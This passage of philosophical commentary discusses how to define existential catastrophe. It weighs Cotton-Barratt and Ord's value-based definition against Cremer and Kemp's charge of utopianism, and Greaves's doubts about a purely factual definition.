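Despite the charge of utopianism, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition doesn't require a posthuman future, because they use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world. Someone whose ideal is a few million people farming peacefully on Earth can use the definition as it stands, and may conclude that settling other galaxies would be a catastrophe. In practice, though, the results will reflect the values of the people who apply the definition, and Cremer and Kemp have reason to worry if those people mostly think alike.

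Measuring a loss against the future's expected value instead of the best possible future also answers part of the charge. A society that never had much chance of reaching utopia suffers no catastrophe by failing to reach it. This answer is less effective for someone who believes AI will probably bring about utopia, because for that person even a happy, ordinary future could be a drastic loss.

Another way to avoid disputed values would be to define existential catastrophe in purely factual terms. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested this might have advantages, but the only factual definition anyone has offered is extinction, which leaves out tyranny. She also doubts that a factual definition would help people with different values discuss the subject. They would either agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those are, or agree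 on how bad existential catastrophes are and disagree about which events count, and she thinks neither is clearly better. Agreeing on the events does have one practical advantage, because people can then find out whether such an event has happened without first settling what makes a future good.
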